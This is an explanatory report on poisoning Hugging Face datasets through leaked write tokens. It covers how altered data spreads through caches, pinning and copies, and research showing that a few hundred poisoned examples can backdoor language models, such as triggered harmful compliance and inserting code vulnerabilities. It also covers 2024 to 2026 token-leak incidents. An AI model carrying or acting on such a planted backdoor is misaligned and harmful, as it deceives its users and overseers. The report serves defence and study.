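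Unless the attacker rewrote the repository's history, the commit would stay on a public page, the original file would remain available, and anyone with an older copy could prove that the data had changed. Someone who compared hashes could discover the edit on the first day, but it could go unnoticed for years if nobody did. The number of people who make such comparisons is unknown. Jiang and colleagues could not easily measure even how often users request a particular commit hash, because users do this on their own computers.

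## How far an altered dataset would spread, and how many rows it takes to affect a model

A dataset file altered with an exposed token has no effect until someone downloads it and trains a model on it. Whether a user receives the altered file depends mostly on how their program requests the dataset.

### What a loading call fetches

Python users usually load a dataset from the Hub with the function load_dataset, which needs only the dataset's name. According to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, the function finds the data files, downloads them and converts them into a table. It takes the files from the main branch unless the user specifies another revision, and none of the example calls on its reference page specifies one. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* describes the same default for the functions that download single files or whole repositories.

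In the laboratory's case, everyone who loads the dataset for the first time after the edit without specifying a revision immediately gets the 250 altered rows. The Hub delivers large files through a network of servers that keep copies for 24 hours by default, but these copies don't delay the change. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* explains that the servers store each file under its hash, so they cannot deliver the old file in place of the new one. For the same reason, a repair would also reach new users immediately.

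### What happens to people who already have the data

Someone who loaded the dataset before the edit has a copy in their cache, a folder on their disk that saves them from downloading the same files again. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the cache has a separate folder for each commit the user has downloaded, and a small file for each branch or tag that records the commit the branch or tag last pointed to. When the user loads the dataset again, the library looks up the current commit on main and downloads any file that has changed. Without an internet connection, it uses the last version on disk.

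The cache therefore keeps people who have already downloaded the dataset on the original data only while they work offline. According to a reply in the forum thread *Load_dataset() doesn't load ONE of the Subset*, the cache refreshes automatically as long as the user is online. Hugging Face's *Cache management* doesn't make this obvious, since it states that the library reuses a dataset by default if it already exists.

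The refresh doesn't always work as people expect. The user in that thread saw 3 rows on their own laptop and 50 on another. In *How exactly does datasets versioning work?*, a dataset's owner uploaded new files, ran a test command, and got the old ones. A reply suggested that the owner's loading script caused this because it gave the files' full web addresses, and the cache didn't check whether the files had changed. Some of the laboratory's old users might stay on the original data through accidents like these, but they couldn't rely on it.

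The cache is more useful as evidence, because downloading a new version doesn't overwrite the old one. Each version stays in its own folder, named after its commit hash, until the user clears it. A user who loaded the dataset both before and after the edit may have both versions on disk without knowing it, and can compare them.

Users who stream a dataset don't have this evidence, because streaming reads the rows over the internet as the program needs them and saves no copy to check later. A training job that streams from main uses whatever rows are there at the time.

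### Why a commit hash helps and a tag may not

A user can avoid downloading the altered file by pinning the dataset to a commit hash from before the edit, since that hash can't refer to the altered file. The download functions require the full 40-character hash, not the common seven-character abbreviation.

A tag such as v1.0 is only a label, so someone with write access can delete it and create a new tag with the same name on the altered commit. Bandit, a free tool that checks Python code for security problems, has a rule for unsafe downloads from the Hub called *B615*. The rule flags downloads that specify a branch or tag name, or no revision at all.

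| What the user's program asks for | What it gets after the edit |
|---|---|
| No revision, first download | The altered file |
| No revision, original in the cache, online | Normally the altered file |
| No revision, original in the cache, offline | The original |
| The branch main | The same as with no revision |
| A tag on an earlier commit | The original, unless the attacker moves the tag |
| The full hash of an earlier commit | The original, or an error if neither the Hub nor the cache has it |

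Pinning preserves a bad version as well as a good one. A user who first pins the dataset the day after the edit will keep using the altered rows even after the laboratory repairs main. Pinned users also miss legitimate corrections until they choose a newer commit. Still, a project is easier to investigate when its versions change only because someone decided to change them. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of how open-source projects reuse trained models, recommends stating the version even apart from the risk of attack, because model owners' updates and bug fixes can change a project's results.

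Before Lasso's search, researchers had proposed using hashes to protect training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets that list web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. The image at an address can change after the maintainers have looked at it, so a later user may download an image the maintainers never saw. They proposed that maintainers record a hash of each image when they collect it, and that users reject any download that doesn't match.

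This stops the attack completely, but it also rejects images that a website has changed for innocent reasons. A hash that ignores small changes would keep more of these images, but an attacker could design an image to fool it. Pinning on the Hub mostly avoids this problem because the data and its earlier versions are in one repository. If the owner corrects a typo, a user who pinned the earlier version still gets the complete old file.

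### How many projects pin

*Silent Injection*, an undated audit by security researchers Hinds and Kammel, found that almost no public projects pin everything they load from the Hugging Face Hub to a specific commit. The audit started with the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. A program scanned their code, without running it, for calls that download from the Hub without a commit hash. It rated 1,618 repositories unsafe, 48 partly safe and 2 safe.

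That makes 97% of the repositories unsafe. The audit's headline figure is 99%, apparently because it also counts partly safe repositories, which presumably pin only some of their downloads. The repositories belonged to 1,100 organizations and contained 15,320 vulnerable files, or about nine per repository.

The audit covered only public code, and a company's private training scripts could be stricter or less strict than what it publishes. Reading code without running it can produce false alarms, for example when a script takes the revision from a separate settings file. The ratings don't show whether anyone still runs the code, and a project that loads one small file for a test can get the same rating as one that trains a large model.

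The audit's main limitation for the laboratory's dataset is that most of the calls it covered load models or their supporting files. It also covered load_dataset but has no separate figure for datasets. Developers may be more careful with training data, though Hugging Face's defaults give them no particular reason to be.

These limitations probably don't change the overall conclusion, since almost two-thirds of the repositories would still be unsafe if a third of the unsafe ratings were wrong. But the result may be out of date, because Hinds and Kammel also developed the Bandit rule, which could have led some projects to start pinning.

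Some published papers also fail to state which version of a dataset they used. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), which examines whether other researchers could reproduce the results of papers in that field, counts this omission as a "versioning smell", or warning sign. If a paper on a new code model names the laboratory's dataset but not its version, a reader cannot tell whether the model was trained on the original rows or the altered ones.

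### Copies that outlast the repair

Pinning and caching apply to people who load the dataset from the laboratory's own repository. Many others would get its rows from versions made by developers who filter the dataset, combine it with others, or upload a copy under their own account. Each version uses the data as it was on the day the developer copied it.

IBM trained its Granite code models partly on CommitPackFT. If the dataset's owners corrected a mistake in it today, the models IBM has already trained would not change. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with CommitPackFT.

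Even research on poisoning uses copied datasets. Some experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used text from the Pile, a large public collection for training language models. The text came from pile-val-backup, a copy on the Hub under the account mit-han-lab. Copying also spreads leaked secrets, and the security company Truffle Security later found one key in 1,131 datasets.

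Suppose three developers use the laboratory's 80,000 rows while the altered file is on main:

- One keeps the better half of the rows. If her filter doesn't detect the flaws, she has about 125 of the 250 altered rows.
- Another adds 320,000 rows from other datasets. His mixture contains all 250.
- A third takes a random sample of 5,000 rows, which contains about 16.

The laboratory then discovers the edit and restores the original. This doesn't change the three derived datasets or any model trained on them. Each developer would have to hear about the repair, work out when they made their copy, and rebuild their dataset. Someone who trained on the mixture may not know that it contains the laboratory's dataset. The laboratory can't use its download count to find these people, because they downloaded the data from another repository.

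Many ordinary software projects partly solve this with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package they use, including packages that other packages brought in. When a package turns out to be malicious, a developer can search the list for it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems need an equivalent, because they combine many parts without a record of which versions belong together. A commit hash in a loading call records only the version loaded at that step. If the mixture's owner pins the laboratory's dataset, a user of the mixture can't see that unless the owner writes it down.

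Flawed code could also spread without anyone copying a row. A model that had learned a flaw from the laboratory's data might repeat it when a developer used it to write answers for a new dataset, and comparing the two datasets would reveal no shared rows.

### How many poisoned examples a model needs

A wide spread matters only if 250 altered rows can change how a model behaves. Poisoning research often studies backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Standard tests can therefore miss the backdoor.

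Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have to plant far more text for a large model than for a small one, since large models train on more. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the amount an attacker needs does grow with the size of the training data.

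The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse.

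With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training. It didn't work with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The matching number is a coincidence, and this result doesn't show that the stranger's 250 rows would work. Souly and colleagues added their documents during pretraining, the first stage of training, while developers use code instruction datasets later, in fine-tuning. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than writing working code with a hidden flaw.

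Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the laboratory's case. In one, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In another, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rows.

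The laboratory's dataset is within that range, and 250 is well above 90. But in the GPT-3.5-turbo attack, the number needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example affects the model. Changing it moved the number from 20 to 90. An attacker who alters a public dataset can't control the learning rates other people choose.

The poisoned models could pass for normal ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. It also got 75% of a set of easy science questions right, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned without any poison, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have preferred the poisoned model. Both did worse than the original model, which got 95%, partly because fine-tuning had made them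 bad at answering with a letter.

One likely reason clean data makes so little difference is that larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out. Another is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the model learns about it. If this is right, the result may not apply to an attack without a trigger. For example, if the stranger wanted a model to write insecure database queries for everyone, the model would learn the opposite from the dataset's other answers about databases, most of which are presumably secure.

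### Experiments with code

Research on code models gives some support to this distinction. *Poison with Style* (2026) used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of flaw, to measure how often ordinary code models write vulnerable code. For random prompts, less than 2% of the output was vulnerable, which the paper attributes mainly to the models' safety training. It also notes that fine-tuning a model to produce one type of flaw takes many examples, because programs with the same type of flaw can do very different things. A stranger with 250 rows would probably do better to choose a narrow target, such as one kind of request, than to try to make all of a model's code worse.

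*Train in Vain* (2026) tested how poisoning part of a code model's fine-tuning data affects the model's ability. The method, FunPoison, is a defense that lets the owner of a code dataset alter the code so that it still works but harms any model trained on it without permission. The study measured how often a model solved a programming problem within three or five attempts.

Models fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned did clearly worse than the baseline, and the damage grew at 50% and 100%. StarCoderBase, an open code model, was more sensitive. With 1% of the data poisoned, it performed about as well after fine-tuning as it had before. The effect also appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters.

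In the laboratory's dataset, 1% would be 800 rows and 10% would be 8,000. The stranger altered about 0.3%, less than any rate at which *Train in Vain* reports damage. That study also measured whether code worked, rather than whether it was secure. An attacker who wants people to use the model's code would try not to make the model less capable, because users would notice.

The study also tested other poisoning methods, which generally had little effect unless all the data was poisoned. Some of the resulting models did better than one trained on clean data. Souly and colleagues' result therefore applies to the simple, triggered behaviors they tested, and doesn't show that a few hundred bad examples will always outweigh any number of good ones. They write that nobody yet knows whether more complex behaviors need more data.

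### Would ordinary data preparation dilute the effect?

Developers usually filter a public dataset, remove duplicates, and mix it with other data before training on it, and they often train the model further afterwards. Each of these steps could weaken the attack, though some would weaken it much more than others.

**Filtering** works if it checks for security flaws. A common filter checks whether the code runs and passes its unit tests, but the stranger's answers would pass because their code still works. A security scanner such as CodeQL is a better choice because it could find many familiar flaws. It would also flag accidental flaws in the original data, though, and short pieces of code often lack the context it needs.

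Other methods search for rows that differ statistically from the rest. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025), a paper on poisoned code datasets, warns that some of these methods can remove keywords, punctuation or parts of names by mistake. Such mistakes usually do more harm in code than in English text, because a missing bracket can stop a program from running.

**Removing duplicates** would do little, because the stranger changed 250 different answers rather than adding the same one 250 times. If a mixture contained both an old and a new copy of the laboratory's dataset, each altered row would be a near-duplicate of its original. The program would keep one of the two and could delete the safe one.

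Adding 320,000 clean rows reduces the altered share from 0.31% to 0.06%, but this dilution may do little to weaken the effect on a model. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a hundred times as much clean data made almost no difference. They fitted an equation to the results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely rises as the dataset grows. They caution that other equations could fit the same results, and they ran most of the tests with 100,000 examples only once because of the cost.

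Taking a smaller sample should help more than mixing, which lowers the share of altered rows but not their number. The developer who sampled 5,000 rows has about 16 altered ones, fewer than the 50 to 90 that the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo normally needed. *OctoPack* trained its own models on a sample of that size. This protection is accidental, however, and training on the same sample several times might weaken it.

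Later training has the best evidence for weakening a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the Llama backdoor almost disappeared. In pretraining, more clean text also weakened a backdoor, but slowly. As a substitute for safety training, they trained two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch to German on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%.

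That last test favored the defender because the researchers knew that the unwanted behavior was answering in German and could train directly against it. A developer who doesn't know that the laboratory's dataset was altered wouldn't know which security flaw to correct, although general training on secure code might help.

Other research is less encouraging. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. One of those backdoors made the model insert vulnerabilities into code. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the largest models were the easiest to poison and common defenses could not remove the resulting behavior.

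A developer can also test the finished model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for vulnerable code in a model's output without needing access to its parameters. The study used poisoned data that other researchers had released with an earlier attack, CodeBreaker, so its results may not apply to unpublished attacks.

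None of these experiments followed an edit from a public dataset into a model that people use. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic later training. A large company that trains a model through several more stages has a reasonable chance of weakening the stranger's edit without knowing about it. A small team has much less protection if it fine-tunes an open model on the laboratory's dataset and publishes the result the same day.

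## 2024: tokens held by the platform's own services, and the first limits on token scope

The tokens Lasso found had leaked because their owners put them in public files. Two events in 2024 showed that outsiders could also reach tokens inside Hugging Face's own services, even when the owners had not published them.

### The conversion bot

The first event involved a Hugging Face service that converted models to a safer file format. Many models come as pickle files, which can run code when someone opens them. Hugging Face developed a replacement format, Safetensors, which stores a model's numbers and no code, and set up a Space to convert older models. When a visitor entered a repository's name, the service downloaded the model, converted it, and opened a pull request with the new file from SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model,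 including someone else's.

In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer reported that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service. According to its report, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, the service opened the files it was converting in a way that let them run code, and the access token for the service's bot was in the same environment. The researchers tried the attack on their own copy of the service, then submitted a test model to the real one. Their code ran there and contacted an outside server, so an attacker could have sent the token out the same way. HiddenLayer says it did not take the token and stopped once it had confirmed the problem.

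Hugging Face had received a warning about this weakness almost a year earlier. EleutherAI had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the Safetensors library in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, described how an attacker could upload a malicious model to the Hub and run code there when the conversion script opened it. They rated the attack as easy but its severity as "undetermined", because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the Hub or what protections it had.

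The auditors recommended warning users in the short term and, in the long term, restricting what the script could load or removing it. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved. The warning helps people who are about to run the script on their own computers. But Hugging Face knew, as the auditors did not, that it was also running the script in a hosted service, which opened files automatically with nobody there to read the warning.

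### What the bot's token could do

The bot's token could open a pull request on any public repository, but it could not change other people's repositories directly, because someone with write access had to accept the request. Ordinary members can open pull requests too, so an attacker would mainly have gained the ability to open them under the bot's name.

That name was valuable because owners expected the bot to send them security improvements. They also couldn't easily check what it sent, because the website can't show what changed inside a large model file. HiddenLayer points out that an attacker could have offered a different model, or one with a backdoor, and that many owners would probably have accepted it.

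By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), a press release, describes these contributions as pull requests but doesn't say how many the owners accepted. HiddenLayer also looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft. Those whose owners had accepted a file from the bot had a combined 16,342,855 downloads in the previous month. One Google image model had 3,836,972 downloads that month. Its owners had accepted the bot's pull request but rejected another that would have changed the model's description. This is only one case, and the rejected edit may have been poor.

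The press release also mentions 905 Google and Microsoft models, which is the number the two companies had on the Hub, not the number the bot had changed.

These figures are better evidence of trust in the bot than of harm. HiddenLayer, which sells software for finding malicious models, found no sign of tampering in the Google model and reported no actual attack. It did ask whether someone might have compromised the service earlier, and advised owners to check their models. Owners can use a program to compare the old file with the new one, because a conversion without tampering should leave the model's numbers unchanged.

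The bot converted only models, so a pull request from it to change a code instruction dataset would have looked odd and given the dataset's owner good reason to reject it.

Users' own tokens put datasets at more direct risk than the bot's token did, because anyone who stole a write token could change its owner's datasets without a pull request. Owners had to give the service a token to convert a private repository. HiddenLayer built a Space that imitated the service and found that one visitor's code could stay active and affect later visitors. An attacker might therefore have altered other people's models during conversion and collected the tokens they entered. HiddenLayer did not try this on the real service.

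The service ran in a container, isolated from the rest of Hugging Face's systems. HiddenLayer considered this a good first step, but argued that untrusted code should not run inside an application that performs an important service. Hugging Face could have used one container to open the submitted files and another to hold the token and post the results. Limiting what the token could access would have helped less, since the bot needed to reach every public repository.

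HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. HiddenLayer does not say what Hugging Face did in response.

### The Spaces disclosure of May 31

Demo apps often need credentials. An app that uses a private model needs a token to download it, and an app that sends questions to another company's model needs a key for that service. Hugging Face encourages developers to follow the usual advice and keep these credentials out of their code by storing them as secrets, which the app can read. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* notes that these secrets could include keys for services such as OpenAI's.

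According to Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure*, published on May 31, 2024, the company had detected unauthorized access to its Spaces platform earlier that week. It suspected that someone had read the secrets of some Spaces, but did not say it had confirmed this. Some summaries present the exposure of tokens and keys as fact, including the AI-generated description in OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

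Hugging Face revoked "a number of" its own tokens that were among the secrets, and emailed their owners. It could not cancel keys for other companies' services, so it advised users to replace any key or token they had stored. It also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities.

The notice does not include several facts that would show how serious the incident was:

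- how the intruder got in, and how long they had access;
- how many Spaces, users and tokens the incident affected;
- how many of the revoked tokens had write access;
- whether anyone used a token before Hugging Face revoked it.

SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about the number of users or the origin of the intrusion. TechTarget also got no reply before publishing *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*, which suggested that the scope could be substantial because Hugging Face had urged all users to act. That is weak evidence, since a company that didn't yet know which secrets an intruder had read would sensibly give everyone the same advice. Hugging Face promised to keep investigating but has not added findings to the notice.

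SC Media and ITPro mention research that the security company Wiz published in April. Wiz uploaded manipulated models to Hugging Face, executed code on the service that runs models for users, and gained further access from there. It worked with Hugging Face to reduce the risk. The articles present this as another recent security problem, and neither connects it to the intrusion in May.

The possible harm depended on what each secret allowed. Suppose the researcher with the weekly notebook also runs a Space that saves visitors' corrections to her dataset. The app has to write to the dataset, so she stores her write token as a secret. Until Hugging Face revoked the token, an intruder who read it could have changed any of the 43 repositories she could write to.

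Revoking the token would not have undone those changes. She would have had to look through the commit histories for uploads under her name that she didn't make, and ask the laboratory and the volunteer project to do the same. In its notice, Hugging Face told users to replace their credentials but did not advise them to check their repositories.

### Fine-grained tokens become the default

The notice also recommended switching to fine-grained tokens, which it called "the new default". Hugging Face had announced them in a short staff post, which gave the example of someone working with an outside organization. A write token would give that person's program access to everything the person could reach, so they could instead create a token that worked only for that organization's repositories. The post is undated, but the tokens were available by May 31, so Hugging Face must have designed them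 before it knew about the intrusion.

After Lasso's report, Hugging Face told TechTarget that companies would get finer permissions. It eventually gave them to every member, including students and independent researchers, who also publish widely used datasets.

When someone creates a fine-grained token, they choose which repositories or organizations it covers and what access it gives. The researcher could create one with write access only to her own dataset. Anyone who found it in her notebook could alter one repository instead of 43, and could not read the laboratory's private models.

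A fine-grained token would not make a member's own dataset any safer. A token used for weekly uploads must be able to replace the data file, so a thief could replace it too. If the repository holds a popular code dataset, it may be the only one an attacker wants. Fine-grained tokens therefore mostly protect the other repositories that the member can change.

The new default also did not change tokens that people had already created. Hugging Face asked members to consider switching, but they had to replace the old token themselves in every notebook, server and Space that used one. People who had forgotten many of their tokens were probably the least likely to replace them all.

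### Why organization tokens lasted until 2024

In the same notice, Hugging Face said it had completely removed organization tokens in the previous few days to improve traceability. A personal token identifies the member whose account it uses, while an organization token identified only the organization. Many people might have had a copy of an organization token, so the organization could not easily tell whose copy had been misused.

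Hugging Face was keeping organization tokens until a replacement was ready, as a staff member had told frisokingma. If it had removed them sooner, companies would have had to run their applications on employees' personal tokens, which could access far more than the applications needed.

The staff member suggested a separate "machine user" account as a temporary solution, but frisokingma replied that some publishers required a real person's name. Meta, for example, asked people to apply for access to Llama both on the Hub and on its own site, using the same email address.

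Fine-grained tokens gave companies the narrow access that the staff member had promised, but each token still belonged to a user account. If the employee who created a token left the company, the application using it would lose access, as frisokingma had feared. A machine user could still solve this where the publisher allowed one.

Hugging Face's servers were already rejecting organization tokens for reading and writing when Lasso published its report, so it isn't clear what the company still had to remove in May 2024. Some of its services may still have accepted the tokens, or the company may have deleted the remaining tokens and the code that supported them.

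### Protecting stored secrets and finding leaked ones

Hugging Face also began using a key management service for Spaces secrets. Such a service keeps encryption keys separate from the data they protect and controls which programs may use them. Someone who copied the stored secrets could not read them without access to the keys.

An app still needs the readable token when it runs, so encrypting the stored copy doesn't help if an attacker can run code inside the app. HiddenLayer's attack on the conversion service would have worked even if the stored token had been encrypted. Encryption might have stopped the intruder in May, depending on how they reached the secrets, which Hugging Face did not explain.

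Hugging Face also wrote that it had improved its system for finding leaked tokens and "proactively" invalidating them. This sounds like the stronger of the two options Lanyado had suggested, but Hugging Face didn't say in the notice where the system searched or how many tokens it had cancelled. In its September announcement about scanning files on the Hub, the company mentioned only emailing users, though it may have cancelled its own tokens as well.

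The scanning used TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets and tests whether they work. Hugging Face was already using it on its own code. On June 10, ten days after the disclosure, *feat(ci): add trufflehog secrets detection* (McPatate, 2024) added a check for leaked secrets on every commit to one of the company's libraries. The change doesn't mention the intrusion, so the timing may be a coincidence.

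Hugging Face did not email Hub users about secrets that failed TruffleHog's test. It warned that these secrets could still be dangerous, because the test can fail when the service that issued the secret is temporarily down.

The partnership also gave members a version of TruffleHog for searching their own repositories, including discussions and pull requests. At first it could not search files in Git LFS, so a dataset owner could get a clean result while a token remained in the data file.

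### The promise to retire classic tokens

Read and write tokens, which Hugging Face now called "classic", stayed in use. The company planned to deprecate them completely "in the near future, as soon as fine-grained access tokens reach feature parity", meaning once fine-grained tokens could do everything classic ones could. Deprecating them sooner would have stopped some programs from working and left their owners without a replacement.

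Hugging Face had taken the same approach with organization tokens, and it was reasonable. However, the notice didn't list the missing features or set a deadline, so nobody outside the company could tell how close retirement was. In August, just over two months later, Hugging Face called read and write tokens "standard" in its summary of security features, which did not mention the plan to retire them. Hugging Face still offers them in 2026.

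### Token policies for paying organizations

Until classic tokens disappeared, any member could still create one that reached every organization they belonged to. The August summary announced a way for organizations to refuse such tokens, though only if they paid for the Enterprise plan. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, the documentation from that autumn, describes what administrators could choose:

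| Policy | Classic tokens | Fine-grained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-grained tokens only | Blocked | Allowed |
| Administrator approval required | Blocked | Blocked until approved, except those an administrator created |

With these policies, the laboratory's administrators would no longer need to find the researcher's notebook. If they blocked classic tokens, the token in the notebook would stop working on the laboratory's repositories, even if a stranger had copied it. It would still work on the volunteer project's repositories and on the researcher's own.

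Administrators could also see which tokens had access to their organization and what each fine-grained token allowed. The documentation suggests looking for tokens that have too much access, are unused, or haven't been replaced in a long time. Under the approval policy, administrators received an email when a member requested access for a new token, and could later revoke that access.

Approval gave administrators a chance to question overly broad requests, such as a student asking for write access to every dataset when they needed to update only one. In a large organization, though, an administrator with dozens of requests might approve them without looking closely. Approval also would not stop a member from leaking a token afterwards.

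Enterprise customers could also divide their repositories into resource groups, for example by team, which partly answered Jiang and colleagues' criticism of the organization-wide write role. In its August summary, Hugging Face wrote that the ordinary roles already helped ensure that one compromised account "cannot affect the entire organization". That is true of an account with the read role, but an account with the write role could change every repository unless the organization used resource groups.

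The policies protected only organizations that paid for the plan and changed the default setting, which accepted classic tokens. A university laboratory or volunteer project without the plan could not refuse these tokens, so it had to ask each member to switch and trust that they had.

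## 2025 and 2026: later scans still find working tokens

Hugging Face's 2024 changes left members largely responsible for canceling or replacing their existing tokens. Researchers who searched again in 2025 and 2026 still found working tokens, some with write access to datasets.

### Leading AI companies on GitHub

In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published a study of secrets that leading AI companies had leaked on GitHub. Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy did the research, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025). They started with the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, and left out the few that had no GitHub presence. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the companies had leaked at least one verified secret.

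The researchers assumed that GitHub, the companies' own tools and other security firms had already searched the companies' main repositories, so they focused on places that most scanners skip. These included old commits, the logs of automated jobs, and forks (copies of a repository under another account), even deleted ones. They also searched the personal repositories of employees and contributors, whom they identified partly by matching GitHub accounts with Hub accounts.

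At one company, which Wiz does not name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz doesn't say whether the token also had write access. It lists Hugging Face tokens among the most common of the serious leaks but gives no count. The 65% includes any company that leaked even one key for any service, so we can infer little from it about leaks of Hugging Face tokens.

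A company can leak secrets even if it has little public code. One with no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub had a leak, while another with 60 repositories and 28 members had none. Wiz thinks the second company probably manages its secrets well, which is plausible but hard to judge from one case.

### Tokens inside demo apps

Wiz searched GitHub, while *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined apps on the Hub itself. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the researchers collected 938,602 public Spaces, along with 33,944 apps from two similar sites, Replicate and ModelScope. They could also download the container image for about three-quarters of the Spaces.

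They searched the text files with KeySentinel, an open-source scanner that some of them had helped develop. It found 3,418 different secrets in 4,846 apps across the three sites. Of these, 125 were Hugging Face tokens, the third most common type, after RSA private keys (662) and keys for the cloud service Aliyun (145).

The 125 tokens are not comparable with Lasso's 1,681, because Gu and colleagues do not report testing whether the 125 still worked. Some owners may have cancelled their tokens years earlier without removing them from the code. Gu and colleagues also do not say how many of the 125 were on the Hub rather than on the other two sites.

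Most of the secrets (2,934) were in the source code of Spaces. Hugging Face's own scanner emails people about a secret but leaves the file as it is, so a secret can stay in a Space long after the scanner has found it. Hugging Face also doesn't email anyone about a secret that fails its test, as a cancelled token would. The findings therefore don't necessarily support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that the scanner has significant gaps.

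One of the leaked tokens belonged to Replicate's official Hugging Face account. Replicate's team had left it in the container image of an official app for fine-tuning models, and Gu and colleagues found the same token in the images of 76 other apps. It probably spread through Replicate's training process. When a customer uses an app to train a model, Replicate creates a new app under the customer's account and copies the original app's code into it. The study counted 1,327 apps created this way.

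If that is what happened, the 76 copies belonged to people who had never handled the token and had no reason to look for it. Removing it from the official app would not have removed it from their copies. Gu and colleagues reported the leak to Replicate, but they don't say whether the token had write access or which repositories it covered.

Storing the token as a Space secret would have kept it out of the code, but the study found two ways in which stored secrets can still get out:

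- **Logs.** Some apps print their secrets to a log while running. The website showed a Space's log only to its developers, but any Hugging Face user could read the logs of public Spaces by another route. The researchers' program flagged 936 Spaces, and they confirmed a leak in 94 of the 500 they checked by hand. Hugging Face masks its own tokens in logs, so these leaks mostly put other companies' keys at risk.
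- **Unsafe input.** Some apps pass a visitor's text to the operating system without checking it properly, which can let the visitor run code inside the app. The researchers confirmed this in 83 of 300 suspected cases, out of 1,442 across the three sites. In one Space, a visitor could have used the flaw to read the developer's Hugging Face token, along with keys for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hugging Face fixed several of the problems the researchers reported and paid them $2,369 in rewards. It had not yet fixed the readable logs when they wrote the paper.

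### Every public dataset on the Hub

The largest search so far was Truffle Security's 2026 scan of the Hub's datasets. The company makes the TruffleHog scanner that Hugging Face uses. Its chief executive, Ayrey, reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the team copied every public dataset repository, including all branches and large files, for a total of 187 million files and 7.6 petabytes (7.6 million gigabytes).

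The team converted compressed formats such as Parquet into plain text before scanning them, so the scan could find tokens in compressed tables that a text search of the raw files could easily miss.

A scanner can test a Hugging Face token with a single request to the identity endpoint, according to GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token*. Ayrey counts a credential as live only if the issuer accepted it when the team tested it.

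By this standard, the scan found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. These make up less than 1% of datasets but include some of the best known. The Stack, a huge collection of public code from GitHub, and its forks together contained 51,571 live credentials. The Dolma family, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes for training language models, contained 28,110.

The true number is probably higher, because the scan finished cleanly on about 670,000 of the about 815,000 dataset repositories. Ayrey doesn't say what went wrong with the other 145,000 or how much of their content the team searched.

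Most of the credentials were for other services, such as databases and cloud storage. Only 787, about 0.4%, were Hugging Face tokens. Of these, 237 had write access, and 70 had administrator rights in an organization. Ayrey doesn't say whether the 70 are among the 237. If the 70 were counted only by their owners' roles, some may be read tokens.

Ayrey writes that a live write token lets its holder poison datasets "across a whole org". Whether it does depends on the type of token and its owner's role, and he doesn't say how many of the 237 gave such wide access.

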